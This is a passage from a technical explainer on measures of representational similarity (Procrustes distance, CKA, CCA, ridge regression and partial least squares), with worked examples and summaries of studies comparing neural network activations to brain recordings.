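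### An exact symmetry of the residual stream

A general rotation is not a symmetry of a hidden ReLU layer, but transformers are different. Their blocks communicate through a residual stream, a vector for each word fragment to which every block adds its output. In many models each block reads the stream through RMSNorm, an operation that divides the vector by its length. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that we can rotate the whole stream without changing what the model computes:

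1. Multiply the embedding matrix, which produces the initial stream, by an orthogonal matrix Q. The stream is now XQ.
2. RMSNorm returns RMSNorm(X)Q, because a rotation doesn't change the length of any vector.
3. Multiply the input weights of each block by Qᵀ. This cancels Q, so the nonlinear part of the block receives the same inputs as before.
4. Multiply the output weights of each block by Q, so that the block adds a rotated output to a rotated stream.
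5. Multiply the final output matrix by Qᵀ.

Stretching fails at step 2 because an unequal stretch lengthens some vectors more than others. After normalisation, the new vectors no longer differ from the old ones by a single linear map, so the next weights can't compensate. They can compensate only for a map that multiplies all lengths by the same factor, which is an orthogonal transformation combined with isotropic scaling. Scaling the stream is harmless in models such as Llama, which normalise only the copy that each block reads. The exact symmetries of such a stream are therefore the transformations that linear CKA ignores.

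Two details complicate the proof. Most versions of RMSNorm also multiply each unit by a learned factor, which stretches the space along its axes, so Ashkboos and colleagues first move these factors into the weights that follow. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean over the units. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all units are equal, and a general rotation moves that direction. Building the subtraction into the preceding weights solves this by turning the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same conversion and adds that the stream can be embedded in a wider one without changing the model's output. Two transformers with different numbers of units can therefore compute the same function.

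Ashkboos and colleagues use the symmetry to compress models. They rotate the stream onto its principal components and delete the smallest ones. With 25% of their parameters removed, Llama 2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their performance on tasks they had not been trained for, and the smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. This gives some support to measures that put less weight on directions with little variance, although the loss in Phi-2 suggests that those directions sometimes matter.

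### Procrustes distance from the cross-covariance matrix

Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖Y − XQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If one system has fewer units, we add columns of zeros to its matrix. Expanding the square gives

‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(YᵀXQ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so we need to make the trace as large as possible. Let XᵀY = GΣHᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix, with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Then

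tr(YᵀXQ) = tr(HΣGᵀQ) = tr(ΣGᵀQH) = Σ σᵢzᵢᵢ,

where zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of GᵀQH. This matrix is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is largest when GᵀQH is the identity, which gives Q = GHᵀ and a trace of Σσᵢ. The squared distance is therefore ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σσᵢ.

This raw distance changes when we scale either system. The Procrustes cosine, Σσᵢ/(‖X‖‖Y‖), does not, and neither does the angle with that cosine, which Williams and colleagues use as a distance. (Some papers call the cosine normalised Bures similarity.)

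In the example, X has units 3u₁ and u₂, and Y has units u₁ and 2u₂. The cross-covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 3 and 2, so Σσᵢ = 5. The sum of squares is 10 for X and 5 for Y. The raw distance is √(10 + 5 − 2·5) = √5, or about 2.24. The cosine is 5/√50, or about 0.71, and the angle is 45 degrees.

### CKA from two tables of similarities

CKA doesn't fit a map. It starts from the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain the inner products of all pairs of stimuli. The inner product of the two dogs, for instance, is 2 in X and −0.75 in Y. We multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the products, which gives 13 in the example. Kornblith and colleagues show that the same number comes from the cross-covariance matrix:

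Σ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ(YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖XᵀY‖².

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared singular values, 3² + 2² = 13. Agreement between the tables of stimuli and covariance between the units are therefore the same quantity. Dividing by the sizes of the two tables gives linear CKA:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

In the example, this is 13/√(82 × 17) = 13/√1394 = 0.35. The denominator makes the score invariant to isotropic scaling. The numerator is, up to a constant factor, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which changes with scale.

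RBF CKA replaces each inner product with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two stimuli and σ is a bandwidth the analyst chooses. It then centres both tables and compares them in the same way. Since it uses only distances, it ignores rotations. It ignores scaling only if σ grows with the distances, so Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fixed fraction of the median distance.

The bandwidth σ determines which distances affect the score. When σ is very large, the exponential is close to 1 − d²/2σ². Centring a table of squared distances turns it into a multiple of the table of inner products, so RBF CKA approaches linear CKA. When σ is very small, each stimulus resembles only itself and both tables approach the identity matrix, so the score approaches 1 for any two systems that represent different stimuli differently.

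### Why the same invariances give 0.71 and 0.35

The Procrustes cosine and linear CKA ignore the same transformations, but for systems X and Y the Procrustes cosine is about twice as large. Procrustes adds the singular values of the cross-covariance matrix, while CKA adds their squares. Because X and Y use the same two patterns, u₁ and u₂, the Procrustes cosine is the ordinary cosine between their lists of singular values, (3, 1) and (1, 2). CKA is the cosine between the lists of squared values, (9, 1) and (1, 4), and is lower because squaring exaggerates the difference in how strongly the two systems weight each pattern.

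Kornblith and colleagues write CKA in a form that makes the weighting explicit. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the patterns over stimuli in the singular value decompositions of X and Y, and λᵢ and μⱼ the sums of squares along them. Then

mean squared canonical correlation = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢᵀvⱼ)² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢᵀvⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

CCA and CKA both compare every pattern of one system with every pattern of the other. CCA weights all pairs equally, while CKA weights each pair by the product of the two patterns' variances.

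The weighting can reverse which of two systems is ranked closer to X. CCA ranks Y closer, because Y has a perfect score and system Z from the previous section, with units u₁ and 0.6u₂ + 0.8u₃, has a mean canonical correlation of 0.8 with X. Procrustes and CKA rank Z closer. The Procrustes cosine between X and Z is 0.80 and their CKA is 0.73, both higher than the values for X and Y, because Z agrees with X on the object, which accounts for most of the variance in X.

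CKA can also be higher than the Procrustes cosine. Suppose two systems share one direction that holds half of each system's variance, and each spreads the other half evenly over 100 directions that are uncorrelated with everything in the other system. The Procrustes cosine is 0.5, the shared fraction of the variance. CKA is 0.25/(0.25 + 100 × 0.005²) = 0.99. CKA can therefore be close to 1 even when half of each system's variance is unrelated to the other system, if that half is spread over many directions with little variance each.

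### Changing CKA while a network keeps working

Because CKA gives so much weight to large directions, a single large direction can also destroy a high score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a representation X with a copy in which they have moved some of the stimuli a distance c in one direction. They prove that, as c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

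ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E × √PR.

Here ρ is the fraction of stimuli that stay in place, m is their mean activation vector, and E is the mean squared length of all the activation vectors in X. PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², a continuous count of the directions that carry substantial variance. For large c, the new direction accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy, so the score depends only on how much variance X has along the pattern that separates the moved stimuli from the rest.

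The formula also covers a single outlier, because after centring, moving one stimulus is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way. With 10,000 stimuli, a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, the limit is about 0.001. The change may have no effect on the next layer, because movement perpendicular to that layer's weight vectors doesn't alter its output.

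The same calculation for the Procrustes cosine gives √(ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E), or about 0.01 for the outlier, so Procrustes has the same weakness. A measure that retains variance will respond to a direction with enormous variance, whether or not the network uses it. CCA doesn't have this weakness, because the change affects one direction in activation space and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. With 1,000 units, at least 999 canonical correlations stay at 1.

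Davari and colleagues checked the theorem on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In its last hidden layer, they moved one class of images away from the others without crossing the boundaries of a linear classifier. CKA between the original and altered representations fell towards 0, although the same classifier still sorted more than 90% of the images correctly in both. A single image had to be moved much further to have a comparable effect. In artificial data made of two clusters, RBF CKA also fell, except when the bandwidth was 0.2 times the median distance. At that bandwidth, two points at the median distance have a similarity of exp(−12.5), about four millionths, so both similarity tables are nearly the identity and contain almost no structure to compare.

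They also trained networks to produce chosen CKA values between their own layers while keeping their outputs close to those of the original network. Accuracy was 85.9% in the original network, 85.5% when CKA was raised between all pairs of layers, and 85.4% when it was lowered between all pairs. Other networks, whose tables of layer-by-layer scores formed pictures of a carrot, a sword and a Christmas tree, reached 85.3% to 85.7%. In the network with raised scores, part of one class had moved far away from the rest of the data, much as in the theorem, although the training objective did not specify this.

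These manipulations are deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter anything like them. But they cite a natural case from 2022, when Nguyen and colleagues found that a few dominant images caused the large blocks of similar layers that CKA had revealed in very wide and deep networks. An analyst can look for such images before trusting a score. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, including Procrustes, especially for downloaded models whose training history is unknown.

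### What a rising score captures first

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) later examined what a model must reproduce to get a high similarity score. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, they started from random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to a neural recording. They used five recordings from monkeys, covering visual, frontal and motor areas. As the scores rose, they measured how well a linear map from the synthetic data could predict each principal component of the recording, and how well a classifier could read out task variables such as reach direction.

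Every measure captured the largest component first, but Procrustes captured the smaller ones at much lower scores than CKA did. In a test with only two components, the measures behaved similarly when the variances were equal. As the second variance shrank, Procrustes still captured the second component fairly early, while CKA captured it only near the end. Random Gaussian data with the same variances as the neural recordings gave almost the same curves, so the order depends largely on the spread of variances rather than on anything specific to the brain.

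Cloos and colleagues explain the order by replacing one component of a dataset with noise of equal variance. If that component's sum of squares is λₖ, the scores between the original and the altered data are approximately

Procrustes cosine: 1 − λₖ/Σλᵢ

CKA: 1 − λₖ²/Σλᵢ².

System X has two components with sums of squares 9 and 1, and the smaller one is the lighting signal. Replacing the lighting signal with an unrelated pattern lowers the Procrustes cosine to 0.9 but CKA only to 81/82, or about 0.99. An optimiser can therefore raise CKA only slightly by matching small components.

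This matters when a small component carries information about the task. One recording came from the frontal eye field of monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when synthetic data had a CKA score close to 1, the attended feature could not be decoded from them as accurately as from the recording. No single threshold worked for all the measures or all the recordings. In a prefrontal recording from a similar task, the score at which the synthetic data held 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to nearly 1, depending on the measure. With Procrustes, the required score was about 0.5 for that recording but more than 0.8 for the frontal eye field recording.

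Part of the contrast comes from the scale of the scores. Cloos and colleagues convert the Procrustes angle into a score between 0 and 1, and a small departure from a perfect match lowers this score more than it lowers the cosine. For example, a cosine of 0.9 becomes an angular score of 0.71. When they applied the same conversion to CKA, it became more sensitive to small components, but in the two-component test it still captured the second one late. They acknowledge that their curves reflect the optimisation method as well as the measure.

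In another experiment, which doesn't depend on the scale, they optimised two scores at once to find which combinations are possible for the frontal eye field recording. A high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA score, but Procrustes scores could vary widely when CKA was high. They also compared CKA with a common form of RSA that computes the Euclidean distances between stimuli and takes the cosine between the two tables of distances. Either score could be high while the other was low, although both measures ignore rotations and scaling. Centring the distance tables first made the two measures equivalent.

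### Distances that add up

Researchers who compare many systems often want to cluster them or place them on a map. Clustering and mapping work best with a metric, a distance that is symmetric, is zero only for equivalent systems and obeys the triangle inequality, d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y). Without the triangle inequality, X and Y could both be close to Z but far from each other.

Williams and colleagues show that Procrustes distance is a metric because rotations preserve distances and form a group. Let Q₁ be the rotation that best fits Z to X, and Q₂ the one that best fits Y to Z. Then Q₂Q₁ is a rotation of Y towards X. It may not be the best one, so

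d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YQ₂Q₁‖ ≤ ‖X − ZQ₁‖ + ‖ZQ₁ − YQ₂Q₁‖ = d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y).

The last step removes Q₁ from both matrices, which leaves the distance between them unchanged. If Q₁ could stretch the space, removing it could change that distance.

Subtracting a similarity from 1 doesn't generally give a metric. Suppose X and Y are 60 degrees apart and Z lies halfway between them. One minus the cosine is 0.5 for X and Y but only 0.13 for each of the other two pairs, which violates the triangle inequality. The angle itself satisfies it, and taking the arccosine also turns linear CKA and the mean canonical correlation into metrics.

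Williams and colleagues looked for violations of the triangle inequality in real data, using one minus the Procrustes cosine as the distance. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of the 1,128 pairs violated it when combined with at least one other region. About 10% of the sampled pairs did so in a collection of 2,000 image classifiers. Using the angle instead never changes which of two pairs is more similar, because the angle falls as the cosine rises. But it can change an analysis that adds or averages distances, and it produced a somewhat different clustering of the mouse brain regions.

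### From Procrustes to CCA by degrees

CCA fits into the same scheme. If we whiten both matrices before computing the Procrustes cosine, and they have equal numbers of units, the result is the mean canonical correlation. Williams and colleagues therefore introduce partial whitening, which replaces X with

X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2)).

This turns each singular value s into αs + (1 − α). At α = 1 nothing changes and we have Procrustes. At α = 0 all singular values become 1 and we have CCA. In the example, the cosines are:

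| α | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (CCA) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 1 (Procrustes) | 0.71 | 0.80 |

X is more similar to Y when α is below about 0.65, and more similar to Z when α is above that. Moving α between CCA and Procrustes therefore changes how much a difference in variance counts. Williams and colleagues also have a practical reason to avoid α = 0, since whitening is unstable when some directions have almost no variance.

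Unequal stretching can change the score at every α above 0, though the size of the change depends on α. Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant doesn't affect the score at α = 0 or α = 1, but it can at values in between. At α = 0.5, multiplying X by 10 lowers its cosine with Y from 0.87 to 0.80, because the added constant 1 − α matters less when the singular values are large. Analysts who use intermediate values should first scale all matrices to a common size.

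The meaning of a given α also depends on the formula. Williams and colleagues give a second version, based on ridge-regularised CCA, that turns s into s/√((1 − α)s² + α). It matches the first version at α = 0 and α = 1, but at α = 0.5 it gives X and Y a cosine of 0.97.

Kornblith and colleagues describe a similar way to move gradually from CCA to CKA, by replacing each sum of squares λ with λ/(λ + κ). When κ is 0, all directions count equally, and as κ grows, the weights become proportional to λ. They advise against using this method for exploratory comparisons. Choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation, the result depends on the number of stimuli, and when κ is chosen to predict new data well, it is less clear what kind of similarity the score measures.

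## What does linear regression ignore, and in which direction?

CCA, Procrustes distance and CKA give the same score whichever system comes first. Linear regression gives the two systems different roles: it uses one, the predictor, to explain the other, the target. Neuroscientists often use it to test how well a network's activations predict neural responses. With X as the predictor and Y as the target, the explained share of the target's variance is

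R² = 1 − min_B ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖².

Each column of B holds the weights for predicting one unit of Y. Ordinary least squares sets B to minimize the error.

Replacing X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix, does not change the set of possible predictions. Any prediction XB can be written as (XA)(A⁻¹B), and any prediction (XA)B′ can be written as X(AB′). The smallest error is therefore the same, and so is R².

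The same argument fails for the target, because the error is a distance in the target's activation space. A rotation Q preserves it: ‖YQ − XBQ‖ = ‖Y − XB‖, and ‖YQ‖ = ‖Y‖. Multiplying Y by a constant changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Unequal stretching changes which errors count. If the singular value decomposition of Y has patterns vⱼ with sums of squares μⱼ, then

R² = Σ μⱼrⱼ² / Σ μⱼ,

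where rⱼ² is the share of pattern vⱼ that X explains. The score is a weighted average, and the target's variances are the weights.

In the four-photograph example, system Z has units u₁ and 0.6u₂ + 0.8u₃, so it explains all of the object pattern u₁ and 36% of the lighting pattern u₂. Z predicts X with a score of (9 × 1 + 1 × 0.36)/10 = 0.94 and Y with a score of (1 × 1 + 4 × 0.36)/5 = 0.49, although an invertible linear map turns X into Y. In the other direction, X and Y both predict Z with a score of 0.68, because linear regression ignores invertible linear maps of the predictor.

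Regression is closely related to projection-weighted CCA. Kornblith and colleagues show that R² is a weighted mean of the squared canonical correlations. The i-th weight is Σⱼ(hᵢᵀyⱼ)², where hᵢ is the target's i-th canonical pattern and yⱼ is the response of the target's unit j. Projection-weighted CCA uses the same formula with absolute values instead of squares.

### Scoring each neuron separately

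Studies of the brain often score each neuron separately instead of pooling the variance of all neurons. They predict each neuron's responses to stimuli left out of the fitting, correlate the predictions with the recorded responses, and average over neurons. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026), for example, averages the correlations over 1,000 patches of human cortex. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, take the median over neurons, divide it by a noise ceiling and square the result. The noise ceiling estimates how well any model could do, given how much a neuron's responses vary across repeats of the same image.

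Scoring each neuron separately changes which transformations of the target the score ignores. A correlation doesn't depend on the size of a neuron's responses, so we can rescale each neuron by a different factor without changing the score. But rotating the target can now change it. When Z predicts X, the squared correlations for the two units are 1 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.68. If we first rotate X by 45 degrees, its units become (3u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (3u₁ − u₂)/√2. Z explains 94% of the variance of each, so the mean rises to 0.94. The pooled score is 0.94 both before and after the rotation.

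A correlation also ignores the size of the predictions. If every prediction is half as large as it should be, the correlation is still 1 but the explained variance is only 0.75. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) compared its prediction errors with scores from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neural responses. The agreement was only moderate, but it became strong when the paper used squared correlations for both, even though Brain-Score fitted its predictions by PLS and the paper used ridge regression.

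Any average over the target can hide which part of the response a model predicts. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, studied brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs several times. They used the repetitions to find directions in each visual area's response space that were reproducibly predictable, and three such directions carried 89% of the total weight on average. They checked which of these directions each network recovered. A trained network and an untrained one of the same architecture sometimes predicted the responses about equally well but recovered different directions. They also note that weighting the recorded locations differently would define a different measure, as the formula for R² implies.

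### Prediction in both directions

Suppose system V has a single unit that responds with u₁, so it represents only the object. Y represents both the object and the lighting, so it predicts V perfectly, but V explains only 1/5 of the variance in Y. V explains 9/10 of the variance in X, because the extra signal is small there. A perfect score shows that the predictor contains the target's signals, but not what else it contains. Williams and colleagues point out that this asymmetry prevents regression from being a metric.

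Fitting in both directions reveals the extra signals. If both scores are perfect, the two systems can produce the same patterns over stimuli, so an invertible linear map relates them (provided neither has redundant units). If only one score is high, the lower one shows how much of its target's variance the other system lacks. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes fitting in both directions with the kind of map that relates one animal's brain to another's. A good model should then map to and from an animal's brain about as well as a typical animal's brain does.

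Networks usually predict neurons much better than neurons predict networks. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (*Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2026) tried to reduce this gap in an image network trained without labels. They added a training penalty that controlled how steeply variance declined from one principal component to the next, then compared one layer with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area important for recognising objects. With the steepest decline, the share of the network's variance that the neurons explained rose from 12% to 29%, and the harmonic mean of the scores in the two directions rose from about 20% to 31%.

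Kostousov and colleagues call the loss in the usual direction modest, but harmonic means of 20% and 31% imply that the network's score for predicting neurons fell from roughly 60% to 33%, though this estimate relies on rounded averages. The gain in the reverse direction is also ambiguous, partly because the layer's participation ratio fell, which left fewer directions for the neurons to explain. The dataset also has only 168 recording sites, so a low reverse score may mean that the network has signals the brain lacks, or that the experimenters recorded too few neurons to detect them.

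### What a ridge penalty changes

Kornblith and colleagues' theorem about representations with as many units as stimuli requires invariance on only one side, so it applies to regression too. A predictor with n − 1 independent units explains any target perfectly, including pure noise. This is the normal situation in brain comparisons: some of the layers that Canatar and colleagues studied had about a million units, and the largest stimulus set had 3,200 images. Researchers therefore compute the score on stimuli left out of the fitting, and they usually add a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression minimises

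‖Y − XB‖² + κ‖B‖²,

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. If we rotate X, the compensating weights QᵀB are the same size as B and incur the same penalty. If we stretch X unequally, the compensating weights A⁻¹B are generally a different size. The penalty therefore reduces the predictor's invariance from all invertible linear maps to rotations and reflections.

The singular value decomposition of X shows the effect. Let λᵢ be the sum of squares along the i-th pattern. Ridge regression predicts only a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the target's component along that pattern, which leaves an error of (κ/(λᵢ + κ))² times the target's sum of squares there. Without a penalty, X and Y predict each other perfectly. With κ = 1, the errors and scores are:

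| | Error along the object, u₁ | Error along the lighting, u₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X predicts Y | (1/10)² × 1 = 0.01 | (1/2)² × 4 = 1 | 1 − 1.01/5 = 0.80 |
| Y predicts X | (1/2)² × 9 = 2.25 | (1/5)² × 1 = 0.04 | 1 − 2.29/10 = 0.77 |

Most of the error comes from the signal that is weak in the predictor and strong in the target.

Even the overall scale of the predictor now matters. If we multiply X by 10 and keep κ = 1, its score for predicting Y rises from 0.80 to more than 0.999. Multiplying κ by 100 as well restores 0.80. Choosing κ by cross-validation from a wide enough range therefore recovers the invariance to isotropic scaling, but no single κ can compensate for stretching some directions more than others.

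Analysts handle scale in different ways. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) adapts its range of 25 penalties to the scale of the data. It also projects the language model's activations onto orthonormalised directions, so that the directions' original lengths don't affect the fit. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) rescales every feature to the same variance and gives each group of features its own penalty.

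Rescaling every unit to equal variance removes differences in gain, but it makes the score depend on the choice of axes. If we scale both units of X to length 1 and keep κ = 1, X predicts Y with a score of 0.75. If we first rotate X by 45 degrees, its two units already have equal variance, so rescaling leaves the 9-to-1 difference between object and lighting unchanged and the score is 0.42. Ridge regression on standardised units, the method used in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, is therefore not invariant to rotations of the predictor.

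Setting κ to zero doesn't always restore the full invariance either. When there are more units than training stimuli, infinitely many choices of B fit the training data exactly, and the usual solution is the one with the smallest weights. That solution and its predictions for new stimuli depend on how X is stretched.

### Two sources of held-out error

Canatar and colleagues use a theory from statistical physics to calculate the error on new stimuli. Let m be the number of training stimuli, ℓᵢ = λᵢ/n the network's variance along its i-th pattern, and Wᵢ the share of the neural variance that lies along the same pattern. The expected error, as a share of the neural variance, is

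E = 1/(1 − γ) × Σᵢ Wᵢ (κ\*/(mℓᵢ + κ\*))²,

with κ\* = κ + κ\* Σᵢ ℓᵢ/(mℓᵢ + κ\*) and γ = Σᵢ mℓᵢ²/(mℓᵢ + κ\*)².

The squared term has the same form as the ridge error above, with an effective penalty κ\* in place of κ. The factor 1/(1 − γ) accounts for the added error from learning on a limited sample. If the network has more directions than there are training stimuli, κ\* is positive even when κ is zero. Regression with very many units therefore behaves as if it had a penalty and learns high-variance directions first.

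The formula separates two properties of the network, its spectrum and its alignment with the neural response. The spectrum is the list of variances ℓᵢ, which determines how quickly regression learns each pattern. The alignment is the list of shares Wᵢ, the fraction of the neural response that lies along each pattern. The error is small when the neural variance lies along patterns that are strong in the network. X is poorly aligned with Y because 90% of X's variance concerns the object, while 80% of Y's concerns the lighting.

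To test the theory, Canatar and colleagues used 516 stages from 32 image networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and recurrent networks. Their neural data were responses to 135 textures in the early visual cortex areas V1 and V2, and to 3,200 images of objects in the later areas V4 and IT. They trained the regressions on 60% of the stimuli with a penalty of almost zero. The formula predicted the measured errors well, with an R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for V1 and V2.

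They then calculated the error for one network's spectrum combined with another network's alignment. For IT, they used a trained and an untrained ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. The trained network's alignment gave a low error with either spectrum, even though the untrained network's variances declined much faster. Alignment also explained why late stages predicted IT better than early ones. Early stages predicted V1 better because of their spectra. These combinations are hypothetical, and training changes both properties together. The theory also assumes that neural responses have no noise.

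Networks with similar prediction errors can align differently with neural responses. Networks trained to resist adversarial images, which are altered to cause mistakes, predicted responses in V2, V4 and IT about as well as standard networks did, but their prediction errors were concentrated in fewer patterns.

The score can also change when a network's weights change but its function does not. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) made such changes to Brain-Score's top-ranked network and moved its score for IT between 0.618 and 0.719, a range of 0.101. The range was 0.039 on images and recording sites not used to guide the changes, so part of the larger range came from fitting the particular data.

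### Does high dimensionality raise the score by itself?

Elmoznino and Bonner examined 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks, most of them ResNets. They computed each layer's participation ratio, which they call effective dimensionality, from its responses to 10,000 photographs. Layers with higher participation ratios predicted IT better. The relation also held among networks compared at the same layer and within the untrained, supervised and self-supervised groups. Human brain scans showed a similar relation in high-level visual cortex, but it was weaker in most other visual areas and absent in monkey V1.

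*Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) treats such results as a reason to distrust regression. Earlier work had used networks trained to track their own position to accurately predict recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex. This region contains grid cells, neurons that fire when the animal is at regularly spaced locations, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that such networks almost never develop grid cells unless researchers choose training targets that produce them. The regression score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the participation ratio, and other groups found the same relation in macaque IT and in human brain responses to sound. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that high-dimensional networks score higher simply because they offer more patterns from which to build a prediction, though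 they admit that this is difficult to prove. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that the scores reveal the biases of linear regression rather than facts about the brain.

Elmoznino and Bonner accept part of this. Their simulations imply that high-dimensional networks should predict neural activity better even if the brain's own representations are low-dimensional. But overfitting can't explain their result, because they scored the predictions on new images. They also found the same relation using RSA, which fits no weights, so regression alone doesn't explain it.

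In the spectral theory, the participation ratio can't determine the score by itself because it depends only on the spectrum. Suppose we exchange the variances of X, so that its units are u₁ and 3u₂. The participation ratio stays at 1.22, but with κ = 1 the score for predicting Y rises from 0.80 to 0.94. Canatar and colleagues found no strong correlation between participation ratio and prediction error in any of their four brain areas.

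The two groups measured dimensionality differently. Elmoznino and Bonner first averaged each convolutional filter's responses over all image positions, because they wanted to count kinds of features rather than locations. When Canatar and colleagues did the same, they reproduced the relation in IT, but their prediction errors were generally higher, which suggests that averaging discards useful information. Elmoznino and Bonner found a weaker relation without averaging. They also warn against comparing participation ratios across architectures, because normalisation layers can rescale any direction. Canatar and colleagues' networks were more varied than theirs. So dimensionality seems to predict the score best among similar networks, where alignment may vary less.

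The number of units is a poor substitute. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) found no correlation between the number of features in a layer and its score for IT, and only a moderate correlation for V4.

Later results don't settle the dispute. In *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026), representing descriptions of film scenes with 128 dimensions instead of 64 substantially raised the average R² and extended successful prediction to most of the cortex. But the added dimensions may also carry more information about the scenes. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) tests whether the richness of features drives the scores of language and speech models. It mainly uses a nonlinear estimate of dimensionality, because the representations of language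 models tend to lie near curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the models have units. Linear estimates gave weaker results.

Kostousov and colleagues come closer to an experiment because they changed the spectrum during training. Their networks' accuracy in predicting neurons depended more on the strength of the training penalty than on the steepness of the resulting spectrum. This counts against dimensionality as the main cause, at least for that layer and that method of training.

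If the brain's representations are high-dimensional, a high-dimensional network may predict them well because it resembles them. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that every visual area it examined represents natural images over a wide range of dimensions. It also cites work by Prince and colleagues, who found that adjusting networks' spectra during training improved their match to human visual cortex.

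## What does partial least squares ignore?

Ridge regression is one way to fit a map from thousands of units to a few hundred neurons. Brain-Score uses another, partial least squares (PLS). PLS can refer to either of two methods. PLS correlation treats the two systems symmetrically and describes what they share, while PLS regression predicts one system from the other.

The statistician Herman Wold developed the original iterative algorithm in the 1960s and 1970s, and chemists later turned it into a regression method. Neuroimaging researchers mostly adopted PLS correlation. *Brain Networks Implicated in Seasonal Affective Disorder* (2017), a typical application, credits McIntosh and colleagues with the approach. In that study, X holds brain scans, one per row, and Y codes the season and whether the person has the disorder.

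### Covariance instead of correlation

PLS correlation looks for unit vectors w and v that maximise the covariance of two weighted sums,

(Xw)ᵀ(Yv) = ρ ‖Xw‖ ‖Yv‖,

where ρ is their correlation. (We again drop the constant factor 1/n.) CCA maximises ρ alone. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, describe both methods as singular value decompositions. For PLS correlation the steps are:

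1. Centre the columns of X and Y.
2. Compute the cross-covariance matrix XᵀY.
3. Take its singular value decomposition, GΣHᵀ.
4. Read off the pairs. The i-th column of G holds the weights for the units of X, the i-th column of H holds those for Y, and the singular value σᵢ is the covariance of the two weighted sums.

These are the singular values that Procrustes distance adds and CKA squares and adds. CCA uses the singular values of the whitened version, (XᵀX)^(−1/2)XᵀY(YᵀY)^(−1/2), so PLS correlation becomes CCA if we whiten both matrices first. For the three systems of the running example, the numbers are:

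| | X and Y | X and Z | Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLS correlation: σ₁, σ₂ | 3, 2 | 3, 0.6 | 1.2, 1 |
| Procrustes, before normalising: Σσᵢ | 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| CKA, before normalising: Σσᵢ² | 13 | 9.36 | 2.44 |
| CCA: ρ₁, ρ₂ | 1, 1 | 1, 0.6 | 1, 0.6 |

The last two columns are the same for CCA because an invertible linear map turns X into Y, but they differ for PLS. The stretching also changes which signal comes first in PLS. Between X and Z, the leading PLS pair is the object, with a covariance of 3. Between Y and Z, it is the lighting, even though the object signals correlate perfectly and the lighting signals correlate at only 0.6. Y has so much lighting variance that the weaker correlation yields the larger covariance.

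Rotations don't have this effect. If we rotate X to XQ₁ and Y to YQ₂, the cross-covariance matrix becomes Q₁ᵀXᵀYQ₂, which has the same singular values. The weights rotate with the units, so the weighted sums also stay the same. Isotropic scaling multiplies every σᵢ by the same number, so their relative sizes don't change. When we compare X and Y, the object accounts for 9/13 of the sum of squared singular values at any overall scale.

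### Predicting from a few components

PLS regression starts with the same matrix but extracts one component at a time. Following scikit-learn's *Cross decomposition*, the user guide of a widely used Python library, we can write it as:

1. Compute XᵀY and take its first left singular vector, w.
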